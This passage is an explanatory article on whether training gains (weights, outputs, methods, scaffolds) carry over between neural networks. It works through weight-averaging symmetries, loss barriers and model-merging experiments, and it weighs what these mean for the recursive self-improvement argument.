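# Whether improvements found in training one neural network carry over to another

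## What a trained network stores, and where an improvement can sit

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. It passes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, through layers of simple calculating units called neurons. The output depends on numbers called weights, which are set during training. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights or more. Developers keep finding ways to make one such network better at something, such as mathematics. Whether the improvement also helps a separately trained network matters to anyone who pays for training. It also bears on an old argument that AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating pace.

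Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. A developer that can carry improvements from last year's model into this year's doesn't have to pay for them again.

### How training sets the weights

Suppose a developer wants a language model that can solve equations such as 3x + 5 = 20. A language model predicts how a text continues. Given the equation and the words "so x equals", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the developer wants "5" to get most of it. At the start of training the weights are random numbers, so the model has no tendency to favor "5" over an unrelated word. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm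 of the probability given to the correct continuation, averaged over many examples. If "5" gets a probability of 0.10, the loss on this equation is 2.3; at 0.90 it is about 0.1.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put. If raising one weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.002, the slope for that weight is 0.2. The full list of slopes, one for every weight, is the gradient. It gives the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so training goes the opposite way:

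new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. After each step the computer takes more examples and calculates a new gradient, because the previous one described the slope only at the previous weights. A network with different weights would have a different gradient for the same equation.

Developers train a network in stages. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of varied text, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model. The text includes plenty of algebra, so suppose the base model can solve 40 out of 100 test equations. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose, in this case on a few thousand worked solutions. The loss and the gradient work as before, and only the examples are new. Reinforcement learning can improve the model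 without worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at each equation, and a checking program substitutes each answer back into the equation and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose the model now solves 70 out of 100 equations. The developer would like the next model to have the extra 30 too. Gains of this sort have become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent progress has come increasingly from further training of the base model and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

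### A skill without an address

If the equation solver were ordinary software, a programmer could transfer the improvement in an afternoon. The code that solves linear equations would be a named function with a clear beginning and end, so the programmer could find it, copy it into the other program, rename a few variables and run the tests.

When fine-tuning raises a network's algebra score from 40 to 70, it typically changes a huge number of weights, most of them slightly, and none of them is labelled "better algebra". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude models learn as arriving "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

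A skill can be scattered across many neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined how several language models, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, add, subtract, multiply and divide. It found many separate neurons, each applying one or more rough rules, rather than an addition routine. A neuron responds to some numerical pattern in the question and makes numbers that fit the pattern more likely as answers. Some neurons that demonstrably affected the answers matched no rule the researchers could name.

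Single neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed roles could arise in other ways. Whatever its cause, the mixing makes it harder to copy a single skill, because copying the neurons that help with algebra, for example, also copies the other things they do.

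The weights may still have parts, even though they form one long vector with no obvious division. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes each table of weights as a sum of very simple pieces. The method favours pieces of which only a few matter for any given input, and it requires the network's output to stay about the same when the others are removed, even if an adversary picks which ones to remove. In a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, many of the resulting pieces had a recognisable job. In the attention layers, which move information between words, the pieces typically ran across several of the built-in units, which is one reason why studying those units one by one had been disappointing. The researchers then used the pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions.

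That is a deliberate, understood edit to a network's weights, which would have seemed far-fetched a few years ago. But it is a single proof of concept in one network, thousands of times smaller than the largest in use.

The program that runs the training is code, and so is the software around the finished model, so an AI system that writes good code can improve both. The training program produces the weights, much as a compiler produces machine code, except that nobody wrote a readable version first. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reports the entrepreneur Richard Socher's slogan for a new self-improvement company, "AI is code, and AI can code," which is therefore a little too simple.

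### Four forms of a gain

The 30 extra equations might be located in the network's weights or in its learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed the second, more abstract view in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought that equating knowledge with the values of the weights had held the field back, because it makes it hard to see how a model could change its form and keep the same knowledge. Both views are useful because each identifies something a developer can hand over, and there are two other candidates.

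An improvement can sit in a network's weights. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it gives a list of changes, which anyone can store in a file and add to another network of the same shape. The addition always works as arithmetic, but it may not make the second network any better at what the first one learned, such as algebra.

The outputs are easier to share. The improved model can write out solutions to a million equations, and a second model can train on them, a technique known as distillation. This works even if the two networks differ internally. But the training data includes only the first model's answers to the questions it was given.

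A gain can also sit in the training method, meaning everything needed to run the training again: the architecture (the network's layout), the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the settings, the tasks and the rewards. If the 30 equations came from well-chosen practice problems and a reliable checker, the developer can apply the same method to a different base model. No learned weights are transferred, so the second model has to learn algebra from scratch and the developer pays for the computing again.

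AI companies prize gains of this kind. In a November 2026 investor video, which Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains what the company calls compute multipliers. With a fourfold multiplier, the company can train a model that used to take 100 units of computing with 25, or use all 100 to train one that would have needed 400. Brown adds that multipliers stack, so a fourfold and a twofold one would together give an eightfold gain. The video comes from a company selling its shares, and the transcribed passage gives no measurements. A multiplier found on one model keeps its stated value on the next only if the method works as well there, and two multipliers can be multiplied together only if their gains do not overlap.

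The last place an improvement can sit is the scaffold, the software around a model whose weights stay fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes in the scaffold the standing instructions, tools, memory stores, skill libraries and the code that connects them. With a calculator and an instruction to check each answer, the equation solver may go from 70 to 85 with its weights unchanged. The comparison with ordinary software holds here, since a scaffold is text and code and can be copied perfectly. However, a different model may still use it less well if the instructions were tuned to the old model's behavior.

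Surveys of self-improving systems draw similar distinctions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts methods first by whether they update the model or the scaffold. Chen and colleagues distinguish gains by how long they last: a revised answer is gone when the task ends, weights adjusted during use last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate. They gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified 139 as AI systems doing AI research, the category in which they say improvement compounds across systems instead of within one. The sorting was rough, since it relied on keyword rules and a single annotator. Still, most work called self-improvement seems to make one system better and leave open what a second system would gain from it.

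Copying a network's weights to another machine and running them with the same software gives the same model, with all its improvements. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, treats this as a great advantage of digital computation over brains. Thousands of identical copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes, whereas a person has to teach another person slowly. But a successor model usually is not a copy. It may have a new size, architecture or training data, and even rerunning the same training from different random starting weights gives a different network. Whether improvements carry over to a different network has a separate answer for changed weights, outputs, training methods and scaffolds, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind.

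### The argument for recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that such a loop would lead to a runaway "intelligence explosion": a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) set out the reasoning in steps. People will build human-level AI. If they use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, they will soon build AI above human level. That system can create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, the successor can do the same, and enough rounds of this produce a machine far more intelligent than any human. Chalmers singles out one assumption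 as most crucial, the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Carry-over enters at the step from a system to its successor. Let G stand for everything a model has gained over a fresh base model. Its builders can bring some share c of those gains into the successor, and the model's own research adds new gains worth some fraction r of G. Then

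G of the successor = (c + r) × G

If r is 0.3 and everything carries over, so that c is 1, the gains grow by a factor of 1.3 per generation and reach almost 14 times their first value after ten. If only 60 per cent carries over, the factor is 0.9, and the gains shrink each generation even though the models are as productive at research as before. Chalmers considers ways in which r might shrink, for instance a 10 per cent rise in intelligence that yields 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 in the one after. A low c would stall the process even if r held steady. The formula is crude. In practice c can change, and a developer can often raise it by spending more on computing.

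For AI produced by machine learning, Chalmers expects people to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Those are gains in the training method, so the argument doesn't require anyone to move a skill such as algebra from one set of weights to another, as long as methods found with one model keep working for the next. The picture of a program rewriting its own source code, familiar from the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, fits a trained network less well.

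People now use the term loosely. Axios applies it to models that continue to learn after release. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) applies it to any repeated process in which an AI system uses its experience, evaluations or products to improve its model, its scaffold or the improvement procedure itself. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it more strictly to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that the company has not reached that point.

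Their essay also contains a small example of c going wrong. Agents running on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". One failure isn't enough to tell how common such failures are, and researchers have begun to test for transfer directly. *NeoHorse-1* mentions a benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, on which AI agents have to change a training algorithm so that later runs inherit the improvement.

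### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers can prove mathematically when two sets of weights, or two gradients, will combine and when they might not, but proofs don't show how often real networks fall into the bad case. To find that out, researchers average trained networks and measure the damage, or add the changes from one model's fine-tuning to another model and check whether the skill appears. Training one model on another's outputs shows how much of a skill passes through behaviour alone. To find out whether a training method works on more than one network, researchers have to repeat it on a different family of models and, because most ideas are first tried on small models to save money, at larger scale too.

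The practice of AI developers is another kind of evidence. It shows what companies find worth paying for, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish, and Chen and colleagues warn that this hides the most advanced work. Finally, growth models calculate how fast a self-improvement loop would run under given assumptions about its inputs and returns. Anyone building such a model has to take a value for carry-over from elsewhere or assume one without stating it.

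## The mathematics of why weights and gradients do not simply combine

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network, even if both compute exactly the same function. The smallest example has two neurons, so it is easy to check by hand.

### Two neurons that compute |x|

A neuron typically multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. One common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Network A takes a single number x and has two such neurons, with input weights (1, −1). It adds up their outputs with output weights (1, 1):

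A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

If x is 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. If x is −3, the outputs swap, so the total is 3 in both cases.

Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Its input weights are (−1, 1), its output weights are still (1, 1), and it computes |x|, just as A does.

Now average the two, weight by weight. The first input weight becomes (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and the second becomes (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The output weights stay at 1, but there is nothing left for them to add up:

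ReLU(0 · x) + ReLU(0 · x) = 0

Both networks compute |x| exactly, but blending their weights equally gives a network that outputs 0 for every x. Uneven blends have a smaller error. If B's share of the blend is λ, the blend computes |1 − 2λ| · |x|, so a blend that is one quarter B outputs half the correct value.

The average is wrong because it combines the first neuron in each network, and A's first neuron handles positive numbers while B's handles negative numbers. The order of the neurons is arbitrary. In a real network, which neuron does which job depends on the random starting weights. Swapping B's neurons before averaging makes the average |x| again.

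### Why B's gradient makes A worse

Suppose the networks now have to learn 2|x|. The loss is the squared error averaged over the inputs x = 1 and x = −1, and training changes only the input weights for now. B outputs 1 on both inputs instead of 2, so its loss is 1. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the training step is (−δ, +δ), where δ is the learning rate. B's input weights become (−1 − δ, 1 + δ), and it computes (1 + δ)|x|. With δ = 0.1, the loss falls from 1 to 0.81.

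Adding the same step to A gives input weights (1 − δ, −1 + δ), so A computes (1 − δ)|x|, which is further from 2|x| than before. At δ = 0.1, the loss rises to 1.21. A's own gradient is (−1, 1), the negative of B's, so averaging the two gradients would give zero and train neither network.

Training the output weights as well barely helps. They should rise by δ in both networks, so that part of the step carries over. But A then computes (1 − δ)(1 + δ)|x| = (1 − δ²)|x|, which is still slightly worse than before the step.

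Transferring a full round of training does more harm than transferring a single step. When A learns 2|x| by changing its input weights, they become (2, −2), so its task vector, the new weights minus the old ones, is (1, −1). Adding that to B's input weights gives (0, 0), and B no longer responds to its input. Swapping the task vector's entries first gives (−1, 1), and adding this makes B compute 2|x|. Methods for transferring updates between real models try to find a mapping like this swap.

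There is a simple test for whether a small step will carry over. If g_A and g_B are the two gradients, then applying B's step to A changes A's loss by approximately

−(learning rate) × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. B's step helps A only if the sum is positive, and here it is −2. If two networks have billions of weights in unrelated orders, the positive and negative products should mostly cancel, so B's step is little better for A than a random one.

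Lining up the neurons isn't always enough either. Take a third network with input weights (3, −3), in the same order as A's. It computes 3|x|, which overshoots the target, so its weights have to shrink while A's have to grow. A gradient is calculated at one setting of the weights, and it can be wrong for another setting even when each neuron does the same job in both networks.

### Why identical copies can pool their gradients

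Developers nevertheless pool gradients all the time when they train one model on many machines. Each machine holds a copy with the same weights and works on its own share of the examples. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, write this for copies numbered k, where copy k has n_k of the n examples and computes the gradient g_k:

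gradient on all the data = sum over k of (n_k / n) × g_k

Averaging gradients across identical copies of a network gives the exact gradient for all the data, because the total loss is an average of the losses on each copy's share, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For example, if one copy of A trains only on the input x = 1 and another only on x = −1, their gradients are (−2, 0) and (0, 2). These average to (−1, 1), which is A's gradient on both inputs together. The copies train on different data, but each component of their gradients refers to the same weight at the same value. After the update, the copies are identical again and can repeat the process. Hinton's point about digital copies pooling what they learn depends on this.

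The copies don't have to stay identical at every moment. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) builds on a method in which each copy trains alone for a number of steps before the copies pool their changes. In its simplest form the update is

new shared weights = old shared weights + η × average of (each copy's weights − old shared weights)

where η sets the size of the step. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, point out that this is essentially the formula for merging fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors to the base model. The result gets worse as the number of copies grows, and also as they train alone for longer, because the copies drift apart and their average change looks less and less like the step that constant synchronization would have produced. So there is no sharp line between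 copies of one model and different models. Averaging gradients at every step and merging fine-tuned models once are the same kind of operation, carried out after different amounts of drift.

### How many ways there are to write one network

A and B are the only two orderings of two neurons. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. To reorder a layer without changing what the network does, multiply its weights by a permutation matrix P, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the rows, and undo the shuffle in the next layer:

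W₁′ = P W₁, b₁′ = P b₁, W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

Here W₁ holds the weights going into the neurons, b₁ holds the constants added to their sums, and W₂ holds the weights coming out. Pᵀ is P with rows and columns exchanged, which reverses the shuffle. Each layer's neurons can be reordered independently, so L hidden layers of n neurons give (n!)^L versions of one network. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number at about 10^3498 for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with a high estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

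In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight also leaves the network's output unchanged, so input weights (2, −2) with output weights (½, ½) still give |x|. Averaging these weights with A's gives 1.5 × 0.75 × |x| = 1.125|x|, which is 12.5 per cent too high even though the neurons are in the right order.

### The extra freedom in transformers

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer has many more equivalent versions than a plain network. It represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Every layer calculates a result from these lists and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer is either a feed-forward layer, whose neurons can come in any order, as above, or an attention layer.

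An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. If the rows of a table X are the tokens' lists, one head computes

head(X) = softmax( X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d ) X W_V W_O

In each attention head, the weights W_Q and W_K give each token a "query" and a "key", each d numbers long. A score measures how well a query fits a key, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that determine how much information passes between tokens. W_V and W_O determine what information passes. The layer adds up the outputs of its h heads, so the heads can be in any of h! orders without changing the result.

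There is more freedom inside each head, because W_Q and W_K affect the scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use the fact that any invertible table M cancels out:

W_Q′ = W_Q M and W_K′ = W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ, so W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The value and output weights have a similar freedom, with any invertible table N:

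W_V′ = W_V N and W_O′ = N⁻¹ W_O, so W_V′ W_O′ = W_V W_O

This makes averaging fail. With ordinary numbers, for example, 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 both equal 12, but averaging the factors gives 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. There are infinitely many choices of M and N, so counting versions no longer makes sense.

Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts M. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then depends on W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R is a rotation, and M cancels only if MR = RM. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that M can then only rotate and rescale separate pairs of numbers. For queries of 128 numbers, this reduces M's free parameters from 16,384 to 128. RoPE does not restrict N. They also prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, the allowed changes by M and N and the reordering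 of heads are the only ways to rewrite such an attention layer without changing its function.

The residual stream has a symmetry of its own. Before a layer uses a token's list, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the list by its typical size, the root mean square. Turning the list (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which has the same length, so RMSNorm divides both by the same number. For any rotation G, then, RMSNorm(XG) = RMSNorm(X)G, and the network's function survives if all the weights that touch the stream compensate:

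weights that take input from the stream: W′ = Gᵀ W
weights that add output to the stream: W′ = W G

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, explain how to prepare a real model for this. RMSNorm usually has trained scaling factors that would break the symmetry, but they can be multiplied into the next layer's weights beforehand. Models with the older LayerNorm also need a step that subtracts each list's average. As *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes, the token table at the start, every layer and the final output table must all share the same rotation G. A mistake in G therefore affects the whole network, not just one head's weights as a mistake in that head's M would.

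These symmetries change gradients too. If someone reorders or rotates a network's weights, the gradient turns in the same way, and plain gradient descent on the same data keeps the old and new versions equivalent. Rescaling breaks even that. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the general rule, in which T is the rewriting that takes the old weights to the new ones:

new gradient = (derivative of T⁻¹)ᵀ × old gradient

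Multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. For example, a query weight and a key weight whose product is 1 could be stored as 1 × 1 or as 10 × 0.1. If the loss falls by 1 for every unit the product rises, and the learning rate is 0.01, one step of gradient descent takes the first version to 1.01 × 1.01, about 1.02, and the second to 10.001 × 0.2, about 2. The two versions gave the same outputs before the step, but afterwards one product is nearly twice the other.

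Kim shows that this can matter in practice, where engineers sometimes use the size of gradients to decide which heads to remove from a model. Kim wrote one small language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, in two equivalent ways and removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient rankings from each. The two lists differed in four heads. One pruned model then classified 94.84 per cent of the reviews correctly and the other 50.92 per cent, barely better than chance. This was the most extreme of 14 such tests, but if the size of a gradient depends on an arbitrary choice of units, it is hard to see how the gradient could record what a model has learned in a form that carries over to another model.

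### The loss barrier

To say how badly two networks combine, researchers follow the straight line between their weights and look for the worst point. Write θ_A and θ_B for the two complete lists of weights and L for the loss. The loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1−λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ]

The first term is the loss of the blend, and the other two subtract the models' own losses in the same proportions. If the barrier is close to zero and the models are about equally good, the models are linearly mode connected. In the example with |x| as the target, A and B both have a loss of 0 and the halfway blend has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Swapping B's neurons reduces the barrier to 0.

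The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which measured error rates instead of losses. It tested 30 evenly spaced blends and counted a rise of under 2 per cent as no barrier. Definitions differ slightly in what they subtract from the blend's loss. Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the plain average of the two models' losses, whatever the proportions of the blend, while *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the worse of the two. If one model has a loss of 1, the other has a loss of 2, and the loss climbs evenly in between, the plain average gives a barrier of 0.5 and the other two definitions give zero. Barriers from different papers are therefore comparable only if the models in each pair are about equally good.

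Averaging two models can also lose part of an improvement even when the barrier is zero. Suppose one model solves 70 out of 100 equations, the other solves 40, and the model made by averaging their weights solves 55. Measured in equations solved, there is no barrier, because 55 is midway between the two scores, but the averaged model has lost half of the first model's 30-equation advantage. If researchers measure the loss on general text instead, algebra may make up so little of the text that changes in algebra performance hardly affect the barrier.

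The barrier is small when the two models are close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the halfway point:

L(average of θ_A and θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)) ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

K is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. The bound assumes a smooth loss, but ReLU has a kink at zero, so the bound is only a guide for networks like A and B. It still helps explain why two models fine-tuned briefly from the same base model usually average well. Song and Zheng add that each neuron has already acquired its function in pre-training, and fine-tuning mostly leaves these functions unchanged.

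### What symmetry leaves unexplained

If order were the only difference between separately trained networks, reordering would remove every barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjectured something close to this in 2021, that most networks found by ordinary training have no barrier between them once their neurons are in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions with a barrier that no reordering can remove. Because they built the pair deliberately, it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it does mean that the conjecture, if true, depends on how the networks are trained as well as on their architecture.

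*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that very wide networks trained on small image datasets can average well without any matching. Suppose A and B have four neurons each, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two. Averaging halves every weight but cancels nothing, so the result is ½|x|, which is correct apart from its scale. Ito and colleagues think something similar happens in their networks, because each network's weights use only a small part of the space available to them. The loss barrier disappeared only after they corrected the scale of the outputs. The effect also depended on training settings that keep the weights within a small part of that space, so width alone may not be enough.

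Two networks may also learn different things. One may recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass around them, and reordering neurons can't turn a grass detector into a shape detector. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that the barrier between narrower networks remained after matching, and suggests that the solutions are "genuinely different". That may be right, but a failed search is weak evidence, because a good match could exist without anyone finding it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best match between the weights of deeper networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

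In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence of a real difference by comparing two popular optimizers, AdamW and Muon. They prove that in a small ReLU network, the two can reach perfect solutions that no path, even a curved one, connects without a rise in loss. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found low-loss paths between AdamW and Muon solutions, but not straight ones. The two optimizers also left different patterns of singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its input in different directions. Reordering and rotation never change singular values, so those symmetries can't explain this difference.

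Finally, the weights may not have the same shape. A model whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token can't be averaged directly with one that holds 5,120, since some weights have no counterpart. Theus and colleagues show that a narrower transformer can be rewritten as a wider one with the same function, which partly solves this problem. Differences in depth are harder to handle. A developer can add a layer that contributes nothing to the shallower model, but averaging that layer with a working one weakens the working one. The models' vocabularies may also differ. If one model stores "unhappiness" as a single token and another stores it as "un" and "happiness", they receive different numbers of inputs for the same sentence, and reordering the token table can't fix that.

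## Experiments that average trained networks

In the two-neuron example, a single swap repaired the average. With real networks, researchers don't know in advance which swaps are needed, so they have to search for them, average the networks and measure how much worse the result is than the two original networks.

### Networks trained from separate starts

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of pairing the neurons in two networks. The first feeds the same inputs to both networks and pairs neurons that respond similarly. The second pairs neurons with similar weights, which requires no data and takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The third, which requires the most computation, trains the pairing itself, adjusting it until the averaged network has a low loss.

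The experiments applied these methods to pairs of image-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the barrier between two ResNets (a standard design) disappeared, which nobody had achieved before. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, the barrier shrank but remained. Matching also left a barrier between simple networks early in training, but this barrier faded as training continued.

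Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two networks trained on different datasets. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but it didn't beat both of them on accuracy. This can happen because the loss is especially high when a network makes a confident mistake. If the probability it gives the correct answer rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the loss on that example halves, but the network may still pick the wrong answer. The merged network's loss may therefore have been lower because it made less confident predictions.

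*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) describes a flaw in using the method on more than two networks. The method matches each network to the average of all the others, but at first those others haven't been matched to each other, so their average probably doesn't work. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one network remains, which takes three rounds for eight networks.

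Transformers need more than reordering because their attention heads and residual stream have extra freedom. Theus and colleagues tested this on pairs of six-layer transformers. For image models on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without matching, 0.45 with a trained matching that could only reorder, and zero when the matching could also rotate the residual stream. For small GPT-2-style language models, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

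The search starts from a match based on similar weights. At each step it blends the two models in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the loss on some training examples, and adjusts the match to lower that loss. The pairing of neurons and heads hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. For the language models, the search took a quarter of a pass through the data, compared with five passes to train each model.

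These models are tiny by current standards. In June 2026, Li and Shen reported the same kind of experiment on public language models with up to 7 billion weights. Most of their model pairs come from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study. EleutherAI trained two versions of each size on about 300 billion tokens, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed.

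Averaging the two versions of Pythia-1B without matching them first gives a barrier of 4.60. Matching by similar weights gives a slightly worse barrier of 4.75, presumably because similar weights don't always work well together. The trained matching of Theus and colleagues lowers the barrier to 0.42. Li and Shen reached 0.28 with a more stable version of it, and 0.23 by rewriting both models instead of fitting one to the other. For most of the Pythia models, the matching used about 410 million tokens, roughly 1/700 of the number used to train each model originally.

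Li and Shen prove that any pair of rewritings has the same effect as some rewriting of just one model, so rewriting both helps only by making the search easier. A measured barrier is therefore an upper limit, and a better search might find a lower one between the same two networks.

The results for the larger pairs vary a lot. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

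| Pair | Barrier without matching | Barrier after matching both | Perplexity of the parents | Perplexity of the halfway blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The barrier stays low for the Pythia-6.9B pair but is more than eight times as high for the OLMo-7B pair, from the Allen Institute for AI, so size alone evidently doesn't determine it. Li and Shen suspect that the gap comes from differences in training data, starting weights or the course of training. They also note that some transformer designs allow fewer rewritings. They ran the matching for 20,000 steps on both pairs, but at a lower learning rate for OLMo, so the search itself may have contributed to the gap. With one pair from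 each family at this size, it is hard to say which result is typical.

### What a low barrier leaves out

A low barrier shows that the blend still works as a language model. The matched halfway blend of the two Pythia-1B models has a perplexity of 22.3, far below the unmatched average's perplexity of about 1,760. But it is still worse than both of its parents, which have perplexities of 17.7 and 17.6.

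Averaging does more damage when the model has to answer questions. Li and Shen tested Pythia-1B on three question sets. On SciQ, which has science questions with four options, the original model gets 83.9 per cent right, the unmatched average 35.5 and the matched average 64.4. On ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, mostly with four options, the scores are 56.7, 29.1 and 37.2. On PIQA, where the model picks which of two actions makes physical sense, they are 71.0, 54.4 and 56.4. Guessing would score about 25, 25 and 50. A developer who already has either parent model therefore gains nothing from the matched average, which keeps about two thirds of the original's lead over guessing on SciQ, two fifths on ARC-Easy and less than a third on PIQA.

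Some uneven blends look better than their parents. With nine parts of one Pythia-1B to one part of the other, perplexity falls to 13.0. The added tenth probably works like a little fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which is a simpler explanation than knowledge passing between the models. The rewriting leaves each parent's outputs unchanged, but it changes how adding a small amount of one parent affects the other, and the search tuned this effect on WikiText's training articles. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the blend with a parent fine-tuned on the same articles.

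The Pythia experiments couldn't have shown much transfer of knowledge, because the two parents were trained on nearly the same text. The Hugging Face pair is a better test because one model was trained on the Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The halfway blend of this pair is much worse than either parent. However, these models also have a different architecture from Pythia, so the difference in training data may not be the reason.

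Averaging requires the two models to have compatible architectures, dimensions and vocabularies. Theus and colleagues did blend an image model with one twice as wide, but the loss rose noticeably in blends weighted heavily toward the narrower model. A company that changes its models' architecture or vocabulary between generations can't use the method as it stands.

### Models with a common ancestor

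Averaging two networks works far better when both were trained from copies of the same model. Frankle and colleagues trained an image network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies further on the same data in different random orders. If the network was copied after an early phase of training, averaging the finished copies barely reduced performance. Fine-tuned models that share a base model have this advantage from the start because their neurons already serve the same functions.

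In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues turned this into a method called model soups. They fine-tuned one pre-trained model several times with different settings and averaged the results. In a more selective version, they added the models to the average one at a time and kept only those that improved it on held-out examples. The average generalized better than a single fine-tuned model and took no more compute to run. Since the models had all learned the same task, their differences were largely accidental, and averaging is good at removing such differences.

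Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced the same year, can also combine models that have learned different tasks:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ)

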